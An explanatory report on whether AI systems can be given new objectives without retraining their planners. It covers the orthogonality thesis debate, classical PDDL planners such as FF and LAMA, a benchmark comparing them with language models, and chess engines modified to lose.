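# Real AI systems whose objectives can be swapped without retraining their planners

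## What it means to change an objective and keep the planner

An AI system that chooses actions needs an *objective*, which specifies the outcomes it should bring about, and a *planner*, which works out which actions serve that objective. In some systems, a user can replace the objective without changing the planner. For example, when a driver types a new destination into a route finder, it uses the same map and search procedure to find a new route. The widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) compares two automated taxis. One works out where each turn would lead, so it needs only a new destination. The other follows fixed rules for when to turn and when to go straight, which work for only one destination, so the designer has to replace all of them to send the taxi anywhere else.

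Trained animals can end up like the taxi with fixed rules. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then paired the pellets with an injection that made the rats ill, so the rats began to reject them, and tested the lever again without giving any pellets. Rats with moderate training pressed less, but rats with long training often kept pressing for food they would now refuse. Repetition alone does not explain this habit, because some procedures produced it after about 360 rewarded presses, while rats in another procedure still adjusted after about 1,054. Predictability seems to matter. When a tone signalled that pressing might earn a pellet, rats that earned one during every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned one during only half the tones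 did not. A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a rat with a habit sensitive to the food's value again.

A flexible rat and a habitual one press the lever in the same way until the food becomes unpleasant. Experimenters withhold the pellets during the test so that neither rat can learn from the test itself that pressing now brings unpleasant food. The equivalent for a machine is a *zero-shot* test, in which the system gets a new objective and no further training on it.

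### A worked example

An imaginary robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid of floor tiles. Each move takes it one tile up, down, left or right. A charger stands in the top-right corner.

The robot's objective can be a *goal*, which is either met or not met, such as being on the charger's tile. It can also be a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and the system tries to make the total large. Here the charger's tile gets 1, every other tile gets 0, and the run ends at the charger. Multiplying a reward by 0.9 for each move of delay favours short routes.

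A *world model* is a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. It might predict that moving up from the centre leads to the top-middle tile, but it contains nothing about chargers. The planner can use it to try out sequences of moves and keep one that ends in the right corner. *Explicit planning* compares possible futures in this way at the time of the decision. *Amortized planning* does this work during training, so that a network can output an action immediately.

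A *policy* maps what the system observes to what it does next. For the robot, that could be an arrow on every tile, leading it right until the wall and then up. A *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a state under a given policy. With these arrows, a tile *d* moves from the charger has a value of 0.9^*d*, so a tile next to the charger has a value of 0.9, and the starting tile, four moves away, has a value of about 0.656.

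If the charger moves to the top-left corner, every entry in the world model is still correct, and a planner that searches with it finds the new best route, up and up again, worth 0.81. The arrows still take the robot from its starting tile to the top-right corner. The value function is also out of date, but this is easier to miss. A planner that looks one move ahead and relies on the old table of values for everything further will steer the robot toward the old corner, where the values are higher, unless the new charger is one move away. The user has changed the stated objective, but the value table, which looks like part of the planner, still encodes the old one.

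There is a partial remedy, which the psychologist and neuroscientist literature calls the successor representation. Instead of storing values, the system stores how often it expects to visit each state. In the notation of *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals could handle several kinds of reward,

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = Mr.

Here r lists the reward of every tile, T contains the probabilities of moving from tile to tile under the current policy, γ is the discount (0.9 for the robot), and M contains the expected future visits, discounted by how far off they are. Once M is stored, multiplying it by the new r is enough to get new values when the reward function changes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* applies the same idea to a rodent in a maze.

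M is specific to the old policy. From the starting tile, the arrows run along the bottom row and up the right-hand side, so M has positive entries for those five tiles and zeros for the other four. If the charger is on the bottom-middle tile, the multiplication gives 0.9, the best possible value. If it is in the top-left corner, the multiplication gives 0, which is correct for the old arrows because they never go there, but doesn't help find the route worth 0.81. *Transfer*, meaning how much of a system's competence at old objectives remains when it gets a new one, can therefore be complete for one new objective and nil for another.

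### Where the objective enters

In a route finder, the objective is data that a search reads when it makes a decision. A search can use any objective it can check or score: a set of facts to make true, a pair of coordinates, or an *evaluator*, a program that scores a finished candidate such as a piece of code or a molecule. If the model is right and the search has enough time, the design ensures that the route finder will succeed at a new destination. The drawback is that every decision requires computation.

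An objective can also be an input to a trained network. A trainer could run the robot with the charger in many different places and feed the network the charger's coordinates alongside the robot's own. After training, if the charger moves, only its two coordinates need to change, and the network's weights stay the same. The input can also be an instruction in words. But how well such a network pursues a new objective depends on what it learned from the old ones. If the trainer used eight charger positions and held back a ninth, only a test would show whether the robot can find the ninth.

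Finally, a system can use its objective only during training, when the reward function shapes the network's weights. Changing the objective then requires retraining. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes model-free learners, which learn a policy directly from experience without a world model, as needing a lot of data and generalizing poorly to new tasks. Retraining is a borderline case for this report because it keeps the learning algorithm fixed but not the planner it produced. It is still informative when the second round of training is tiny compared with the first, since most of the skill must then have carried over.

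### The orthogonality thesis

These engineering distinctions bear on a much broader claim, the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he noted that a search for good plans can run "in the service of any goal". A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complex goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also stressed that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent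 system a chosen goal could still be very hard.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is simple enough to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He began with AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is the same whatever the reward. Armstrong then imagined such an ideal agent designing a real-world machine to pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to name a goal for which both this designer and a strongly motivated human society with a million years to work on the problem must fail.

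Armstrong's argument is most direct for agents with a separate utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. A programmer who supplies that function can replace it with another, and the agent will go on analysing data and computing expected results as before. So the agent's high capability does not determine its goal. In an earlier forum draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong repeated an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it began to feed the hungry.

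Swapping the objective leaves AIXI's planning ability intact by definition, but whether the same holds for a machine someone has built is an empirical question, as the robot's stale value table shows. Armstrong also acknowledged that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans have no clean, separate utility function to remove. For those he relied on other arguments, such as the enormous range of motives that humans already have. The argument from replaceable goals is therefore strongest for designs unlike the neural networks behind most of today's capable systems, which is a good reason to look at what happens when people try the swap on real systems.

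### How to judge a swap

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, claims that "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." The weak form is that, if a goal is tractable, some possible agent pursues it effectively. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because its only difficulty is finding actions that score well. The article tests this with a thought experiment in which aliens pay people handsomely for every paperclip. An agent that simply wants paperclips should be able to make them at least as well as those people could. Neither the people nor the agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once.

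A lower score after a change of objective may only mean that the new objective is harder. If the robot's charger moves from two tiles away to four, the best available value falls from 0.81 to 0.656, even though the planner is no worse. The fairer comparison is with a system built or trained for the new objective from the start, but often no such system exists, so only the old score is available.

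People disagree about how large a shortfall would count against the thesis. In the comments on Arbital's article, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis holds if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources. Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap disappears as systems grow more sophisticated, and he thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high under either standard.

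Some objectives can't be scored because the system has no way to represent them. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI whose objectives can only be functions of its own sensory data. Giving it the objective of making large diamonds in the world would require a different design. Similarly, the robot on the tiles can't represent "reach the charger without scratching the floor", because its description of the world doesn't include scratches.

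So an account of any particular swap has to cover four things:

- what stayed fixed, including any stored value estimates that might carry the old objective;
- what exactly changed, and whether any training followed;
- how well the system then performs, against its record on the old objective or against a system built for the new one;
- which objectives nobody could express to it at all.

### Narrow systems and general ones

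In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They doubt that it holds for general intelligence. People can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine with more than human ability in nearly every domain should be able to do this too, and might then revise its goal. They see no principled reason why a superhuman Go program could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but could not work out that some things matter more than Go.

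Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that an agent needs a standard to reflect on its goals. A paperclip maximizer that compares making paperclips with preserving ecosystems can judge them only by its present goal, and switching usually means fewer paperclips. He allowed for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI that offers 10^17 paperclips in return for a change of goal, and he left open what would follow if there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's goals. His reply seems convincing for an agent in which one explicit objective governs every choice, including the choice to rewrite itself. It is less convincing for a system whose aims are spread through a trained network, because it is unclear whether such a system judges by any single standard. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a 2026 paper,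 makes the related argument that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This argument concerns how minds have arisen so far and leaves open whether an engineer could build one differently.

Müller and Cannon's doubt also limits what a swap in a narrow system can prove. They note that a chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares. An engineer may be able to give it any objective about board positions, but those objectives are a tiny part of what the thesis covers. More importantly, the program cannot represent its own objective or consider whether to keep it. If intelligence does constrain goals through reflection, the constraint would not appear in a system that cannot reflect, so both sides of the dispute would predict that the swap works.

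*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes the claim that intelligence and goals combine freely in every environment from the claim that each combination is possible in some environment. A successful swap in one simulator or game supports only the second. A general system that could understand a new objective, reason about the change and still pursue the objective competently would be much better evidence, because any obstacle to combining intelligence with that objective could have appeared. The orthogonality thesis is that suitable agents can exist, so one architecture that cannot take a new goal does not refute it, though a long run of such failures among the most capable designs would make its practical importance harder to defend.

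## Classical planners that read the goal from a file

A classical planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. "Classical" means that the planner knows the whole situation, that each action has one certain outcome, and that nothing changes unless the planner acts. The objective is usually a few lines of text, which a user can rewrite without changing the program. The robot with the moved charger went wrong because its table of values still encoded the old objective. Modern classical planners avoid this problem by computing their guidance anew from each goal.

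### From GPS to PDDL

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a core program that deals only with abstract "objects" and "operators", and a separate "task environment" for each kind of problem. That version had two environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. A single routine switched between them and blanked the old environment's cells so that the core could not use leftover data by mistake.

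GPS looked for a difference between the current state and the goal, then tried an operator that might reduce it. For each new kind of problem, a programmer had to write a task environment that included the rules of the problem, routines that detected differences, and a table connecting each difference to useful operators.

STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, introduced a way of describing actions that planners still use. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes an action by its preconditions, an add list and a delete list. Going from *a* to *b* deletes the fact that the robot is at *a* and adds the fact that it is at *b*. Facts on neither list stay the same, whereas an earlier planner based on logic needed a special rule to conclude that a box stays put when the robot moves. The goal was a separate formula, for example that some box is at place *b*.

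The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) standardized this for the first International Planning Competition in 1998. A PDDL *domain file* contains the actions and the kinds of fact that can hold, and a *task file* contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. In *PDDL*, McDermott, Ghallab and colleagues (1998) explained that the language was meant to express the "physics" of a domain, and noted that most planners also needed "advice". GPS's table of connections was advice of this kind. A planner that receives only the two files has to work out which actions are worth trying.

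### Searching from the initial state

Blocksworld is a standard test domain in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The domain file defines four actions: pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, and unstack it. Stacking *x* on *y* requires the hand to be holding *x* and *y* to be clear, meaning nothing is on it. The action adds the facts that *x* is on *y*, that *x* is clear and that the hand is empty. It deletes the facts that the hand holds *x* and that *y* is clear.

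A forward search starts from the initial state and applies every action whose preconditions hold. Here it can unstack C or pick up B, and each action produces a new state. The planner repeats this from the new states until it reaches one that contains all the goal facts. This is easy with three blocks, which have only 13 possible arrangements. Ten blocks have about 59 million, so the planner needs a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal.

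The planner FF, which outperformed the other fully automatic systems at the 2000 competition, gets its heuristic by ignoring delete lists, the facts that each action makes false. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) explain in *The FF Planning System* that FF first works forward from the current state, layer by layer, collecting every fact that the actions could make true if no fact ever became false. Once a layer contains the whole goal, FF works backward, choosing an action for each goal fact and then for each of that action's preconditions. These actions form a *relaxed plan*, and FF uses their number as its estimate of the distance to the goal. Building the plan this way takes only polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is much harder, so FF accepts one it can find quickly.

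### Three goals for the same blocks

A user can now write three different goals into the task file without changing anything else. The table gives the number of actions in the shortest relaxed plan, first for the initial state and then for the two states the hand can reach in one move.

| Goal in the task file | Estimate at the start | Shortest real plan | Estimate after unstacking C | Estimate after picking up B |
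|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(and (on a b) (on b c))` | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| `(and (on c b) (on b a))` | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| `(and (ontable a) (ontable b) (ontable c))` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The goal of having all the blocks on the table needs only two actions, unstacking C and putting it down, and the estimate is exact. For the tower with A on top, the relaxed plan is to unstack C, pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B and stack it on C. The real hand must also put C down before it can lift anything else, and it must place B before A:

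1. unstack C from A and put it on the table;
2. pick up B and stack it on C;
3. pick up A and stack it on B.

The tower with C on top also takes six actions. The hand puts C on the table, B on A, and then C on B. The estimate for this tower is lower because, with deletions ignored, the hand can stack C on B immediately and still pick B up afterwards.

The goal also affects which first move gets the lower estimate. Unstacking C is the right first move for all three goals, but it gets the lower estimate for only two. For the tower with A on top, picking up B gets an estimate of 4, while unstacking C gets 5. The relaxed plan after picking up B stacks B on C and then lifts C off A, as though C were still clear. A search that always continues from the state with the lowest estimate will therefore pick up B and stack it on C, where the estimate is still 4. The only move from there is to take B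 off again, so the search goes back to the state in which the hand holds C and finds the six-action plan.

A planner will also accept an impossible goal. If the user asks for A on B and B on A, the shortest relaxed plan has five actions, the same number as for the tower with A on top. The planner must then search all 22 states, including those with a block in the hand, before it can report that no plan exists.

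### Landmarks and the LAMA planner

Fast Downward won the main classical track of the 2004 competition, and many later planners are based on it. It translates the PDDL files before it searches, as *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes. The separate facts that C is on A, on B, on the table or in the hand become four values of one variable, the position of C, which makes it explicit that only one of them can hold. Fast Downward's original heuristic broke a task into smaller problems based on which variables depend on which others, as a parcel's position depends on the positions of vans, and it did not ignore deletions.

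LAMA, the winner in 2008, kept Fast Downward's framework but replaced this heuristic with two others. One is a variant of FF's. The other counts *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan. To put A on B, the hand must first hold A, and A must be clear before the hand can pick it up, so both facts are landmarks for the tower with A on top. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) explains that LAMA finds landmarks by working backward from the goal, looking for preconditions shared by all the actions that could first achieve a known landmark. If the user asks for the tower with C on top, A never has to leave the table, so "the hand holds A" is no longer a landmark.

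The order of landmarks can keep the search away from the false lead with block B. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) discusses a similar case, in which a block put in its final place too early has to be moved again. In the three-block task, the same reasoning puts "A is clear" before "B is on C". LAMA estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks it has yet to achieve, and a landmark reached too early still counts as unachieved. So stacking B on C while C is still on A does not count as progress.

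LAMA keeps separate queues of states for its two heuristics and alternates between them. Each heuristic also recommends particular actions. When the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before, LAMA takes the next 1,000 states from queues that contain only the results of recommended actions. Once it has a first plan, it uses the remaining time to look for cheaper ones. It restarts from the initial state and ranks states by

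f′ = w·h + g,

where *g* is the cost of reaching a state, *h* is the estimate of what remains and *w* is a weight. A large weight favours speed, and LAMA lowers it from one search to the next to put more emphasis on cost. None of this machinery contains anything learned from an earlier goal.

### How well general planners perform

A planner can accept a goal and still run out of time or memory before finding a plan to reach it. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) measured how often this happens and compared classical planners with language models that had to write out a plan directly. The 2026 version covers three planners and seven language models. Besides LAMA, the planners were DecStar, which won the 2023 competition's track for finding plans quickly, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the track for finding good plans.

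The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, 360 in all, using the range of sizes from the 2023 competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some of LAMA's plans for them had more than 1,000 actions. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Each language model had one attempt and no tools. Its prompt contained the domain and task files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. An independent program, VAL, then checked whether the model's plan worked. In *Position*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues recommend new tasks and independent checking for this kind of comparison, since public tasks may be in a model's training data.

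The researchers also ran every task with its names scrambled, replacing words such as "truck" and "drive" with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which treats the names as arbitrary labels. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45.

| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
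| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360 tasks** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

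The planners' results are very uneven. LAMA solved every task in Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors, but only 10 of 45 in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a floor. This is probably partly because ignoring deletions works better in some domains than in others. In Miconic, a lift that passes a waiting passenger can always come back. In Spanner, an agent walks one way along a corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. If nothing ever becomes false, one spanner is enough for all the nuts, so the relaxed plan doesn't require the agent to pick up a second. LAMA solved 15 Spanner tasks and DecStar solved 38, which suggests that search method matters a lot even when both planners read the same files.

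The study changed the action files, objects and starting states along with the goals, so it measures how general the planners are and cannot isolate the effect of a new goal. There are also no results on an "old" objective to compare with, because nobody had trained these planners for one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. The two models were strong in different domains from the planners. Gemini did best in Childsnack and Spanner, which have repetitive plans, but solved only 16 of the Rovers tasks, compared with LAMA's 34. Language models had improved quickly, since GPT-3.5 had solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 only 20. The classical approach had a much clearer advantage in an earlier comparison, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025), which gave 93 tasks from past competitions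 to Fast Downward with LAMA's settings and to nine language models. The planner solved all but two tasks, while the best two models each solved 63.4%.

Scrambling the names tests whether a model's skill depends on familiar words. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 solved tasks to 93, and GPT-4.1 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks, although it generated much more reasoning text on the scrambled versions. In that text, it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. Its net loss was seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it did not recognise, so most of its planning ability on these tasks did not depend on the names or on recognising the domain.

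Classical planners still have some advantages over language models. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. A correctly written planner also returns only plans that work according to the domain file. Language models can return invalid plans, so Corrêa and colleagues had to check every one.

### Objectives that do not fit in the goal

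A basic PDDL goal is a condition that the final state must meet, but many ordinary objectives don't take this form. A user might want the hand never to put C on B. The user might also prefer A to end up on the table but accept a plan that leaves it elsewhere, or want a point for every step when A is clear.

A simple way to enforce the ban on putting C on B is to add a new fact, "C has been on B", to the domain file, make the stacking action add it when C is put on B, and require its absence in the goal. But this puts part of the objective in the domain file. Stating the ban directly would be more convenient, and the original PDDL included safety constraints. According to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, the version for the 2000 competition left them out, along with other features that the first competition had not used.

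PDDL2.1, a later version of the language for the 2002 competition, added numbers that a planner could use and actions with durations. PDDL3, for the 2006 competition, added conditions that must hold throughout a plan, and preferences that carry a penalty if the plan violates them. Objectives in which rewards keep accumulating, with no final state to reach, usually require a different problem description, the Markov decision process, and different planners.

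Fewer planners can handle the extra features. The Australian National University's introductory guide, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, notes that most planners support only the STRIPS part of the language or a small extension of it. A planner that supports a richer objective may still pursue it less well. The 2008 competition gave each action a cost and called for low-cost plans, and Richter and Westphal later tested on 270 tasks how much LAMA gained by taking those costs into account. A planner earned up to one point per task, depending on how close its plan's cost came to the lowest known.

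Without landmarks, a version of LAMA whose heuristic ignored costs scored 220, and a version whose heuristic estimated only costs scored 194. In the Elevators domain, the scores were 29 and 10 out of 30. Adding landmarks narrowed the overall gap to 229 against 217. The planner therefore did better on the new objective when its heuristic ignored it. The cost-guided version scored lower mainly because it solved fewer tasks, since low-cost plans can be long and hard to find. Zero-cost actions are a particular problem because a search can keep adding them without getting closer to the goal. The competition version of LAMA added the estimated cost to the estimated number of actions, and with landmarks it scored 227.

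### The action model and the worst case

Someone also has to supply the domain file, and its vocabulary limits the goals a user can write. If a Blocksworld file doesn't define colour, a user can't ask for a red block on top. If the file contains a mistake, the planner can return a plan that is correct by the file but fails on the real robot. VAL would not detect the mistake, because it checks plans against the same file. Goebel and Zips see this dependence on precisely modelled files as a major weakness of classical planners in robotics.

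Language models can write part of a planner's input. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, by Saraiva and Kirste, describes a system in which a language model reads a request in ordinary English and enters the objects, initial state and goal one step at a time. The planning software rejects entries that do not fit the domain, and a classical planner then searches for a plan. On 2,550 tasks in three domains, two models described between 98% and 100% of the problems exactly. However, the researchers generated most of the requests from rigid templates and gave the models a finished list of actions. The result therefore shows that a user can set a planner's goal in ordinary English, but someone still had to define the actions and their effects.

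Even with a perfect action file, no known method solves every planning task efficiently. Planning in its simplest form is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is just as hard, so LAMA uses methods that can miss some landmarks. Therefore, even when the planner can parse a user's goal and some sequence of actions would achieve it, the planner may not find that sequence in a reasonable time.

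This difficulty tends not to show up in benchmarks. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all the benchmark domains of the time, a planner could in principle find some plan in polynomial time. They developed FF by testing it on Blocksworld, Logistics and six other domains, and acknowledged that this biased the design toward those examples. A planner's goal language treats all combinations of facts alike, but its heuristics work much better for some than for others. Engineers chose those heuristics partly for their success on familiar tasks.

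## Chess engines and tree search told to win, to lose or to play another game

A game-playing program searches possible futures much as a classical planner does, but an opponent chooses half of the moves. The program usually can't follow a game to its end, so it needs to estimate who is ahead. FF and LAMA compute their estimates from each new goal, whereas a chess engine uses a method of estimating that its programmers built for winning at chess. If someone asks the engine to lose, or to play a different game, that method may no longer help it choose good moves.

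### Minimax search

An *evaluation function* scores a position without looking ahead, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains how a *minimax* search improves on this rough score. The program builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward. It assumes that White always chooses the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest.

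Many engines use negamax, a compact version of minimax that scores each position for the player whose turn it is and flips the sign from one turn to the next. *Complete Implementation of WXF Chinese Chess Rules* (2024) describes a Chinese chess engine whose search returns 20,000 for a win, 0 for a draw and −20,000 for a loss. If the search reaches its depth limit first, it returns an evaluation from a neural network trained on 50 million positions from grandmaster games. A programmer can quickly swap the scores for winning and losing, but what the network has learned about good positions is much harder to edit because it is spread over all the network's weights.

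### Three ways to choose between two moves

Suppose a player can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. A higher score below means a better position for the first player under the normal rules.

| Move | Scores after the two replies | Result if the opponent plays to win | Result if the opponent plays to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 or +5 | −9 | +5 |
| B | −3 or −2 | −3 | −2 |

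An ordinary search scores moves as if the opponent will play to win, so it gives A −9 and B −3 and picks B. A programmer who wants the engine to lose could keep the same scoring and have the engine return the move with the lowest score, which is A.

But if both players are trying to lose, A is a mistake, because the opponent will choose the reply that leaves the first player winning at +5. B guarantees a score of −2 or lower, so a search for this game picks B, the same move as the ordinary search.

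Inverting only the last step can go wrong even if the opponent plays to win. For example, a third move, C, might leave the opponent one legal reply, after which the first player chooses between +8 and −20. The ordinary search assumes that the first player will take the +8, so it scores C at +8. The inverted engine therefore chooses A and misses the chance to reach −20.

A game-playing program's objective can be encoded in the scores for finished games, the evaluation function, the assumptions about each player's later moves, and the rule that picks the final move. If a programmer changes only one of these, the program works toward different objectives at different points in its calculation.

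### Engines that play to lose

Programmers have long written chess programs that lose on purpose. One that also crashes when it loses won a prize in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately unreadable code. Later programmers could start from Stockfish, a very strong free engine. In *Worse Chess*, ecrucru (2018) published an adapter that runs between an engine and the program that displays the board. The adapter asks the engine to analyse several moves and passes on a lower-ranked one, so the engine doesn't need to be changed.

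The adapter's sample games show how much the size of the inversion matters. When Stockfish had to play roughly its third-best move, it still checkmated a human who had moved his king up the board toward Black's pieces. With the list limited to 16 moves, it lost to a weak engine in 12 moves and to the normal Stockfish in nine. The adapter also controlled both sides in two games between Stockfish and Komodo, another strong engine, and Komodo ended up checkmating Stockfish in both.

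WorstFish, an account on the chess site Lichess, uses Stockfish 14 to evaluate every legal move, for up to a tenth of a second each, and plays the worst. Its profile reads, "The challenge is trying to lose to me". Opponents who accept the challenge are also playing to lose, but Stockfish's search evaluates moves as if both sides were playing to win. This is the situation in which the inverted engine picks A and gets +5.

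There is only informal evidence of how reliably WorstFish loses. It lost one game by checkmate to a player rated 1223 and drew two games on Lichess, one by stalemate and the other by repetition after 15 moves. In the forum discussion *Anybody ever lost to worstfish?*, players reported that they had drawn with it or forced it to win. One described capturing all its pieces except the queen, blocking the position so that it had few moves, and then moving his own king, surrounded by his own pieces, close to its king so that any check would be checkmate. This takes considerable skill, so WorstFish is probably very reliable against people who play normally and less reliable against people who understand its weakness.

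*Blunderbot*, a blog post by NikiTricky2, describes a similar program, designed to lose, that gives Stockfish 15.1 ten seconds per turn. Martin, a bot on chess.com, checkmated the program in 28 moves, and a stronger bot did so in 13. When it played itself, the game ended in stalemate after 218 moves.

Birchfield (2021), in *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, told a chess forum about Badfish, a modified version of Stockfish. One member thought it was all right at not winning but poor at forcing its opponent to win. Another, CMCanavessi, remembered an older program called Andworst, made by the developer of the engine Andscacs by inverting that engine's evaluation. CMCanavessi said that even a draw with Andworst was impossible because "it would always lose". This is one person's recollection, with no record of how many games he played or which strategies Andworst faced.

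### Why losing well takes skill

Uri Blass, another member of the forum, thought Badfish had the wrong strategy. In his view, a player who wants to force an opponent to win should first play well and capture nearly everything, then use the extra pieces to leave the opponent no choice. Blass posted a game against a program that moved at random. White captured most of Black's pieces, promoted a pawn to an extra queen, and arranged for one of Black's last pawns to give checkmate on move 65.

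H. G. Muller, who agreed with Blass, wrote that people commonly make the mistake of thinking that playing for the opposite goal requires a negated evaluation. For most of the game, a large advantage in material is useful for either goal. Muller's other example was Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of sticks from one heap. The player who takes the last stick wins in the usual version and loses in the reversed version, but the winning strategies differ only near the end. With heaps of two and three sticks, the winning move in both versions is to take one stick from the larger heap. With heaps of one and three, the winning move in the usual version is to take two sticks from the larger heap, which leaves two heaps of one, and in the reversed version it is to take all three.

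Mathematicians call a game *misère* when the rules are the same but the players try to lose. Milley and Renault (2016), in *Restricted developments in partizan misère game theory*, note that winning strategies from normal play in general neither carry over to misère play nor simply reverse. Bosboom and Congero (2018), in *Losing at Checkers is Hard*, proved NP-completeness for a small part of the misère problem in checkers, deciding whether a player has a move that forces the opponent to win on the next turn. No known method can therefore solve it efficiently on boards of every size.

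These results make it hard to conclude much from the inverted engines. An engine that loses quickly to a normal opponent shows that its move rankings can be used to pick bad moves as well as good ones, but almost any player can lose to someone who is trying to win. Losing to an opponent who avoids winning is difficult, and to do it well, a search must apply the reversed objective at every level of the tree.

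### Giving a chess engine a different game

A programmer can also keep checkmate as the aim and change the rest of the game. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) describes how researchers adapted Stockfish to a five-by-five board, mainly by restricting the pieces to part of the normal board and changing the rows on which pawns promote. They used the adapted engine to help build one strategy for White and one for Black, each of which guarantees at least a draw. This proved that the game is a draw with best play.

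The search therefore remained very useful, but the old evaluation sometimes misled it. In some completely equal positions, Stockfish gave one side an advantage of up to +6, which would normally be enough to win easily. The researchers found that some of these errors also occur on a full-sized board, so the new game did not cause all of them.

### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* can do without an evaluation function. It estimates how good a move is by playing many quick games from the resulting position to the end. The program starts with a tree that contains only the current position, and repeats four steps:

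1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position with moves it has not tried.
2. **Expansion.** It tries one of those moves and adds the new position to the tree.
3. **Playout.** It plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and scores the result.
4. **Backup.** It adds the score to the running average of every move along the path, counting it from the point of view of the player who made that move.

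During selection, the program has to divide its time between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule is the UCT formula, which Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, give as

UCT = Q + C√(log N / n).

Q is the move's average score so far, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, and C sets how much the program explores. The program follows the move with the highest total.

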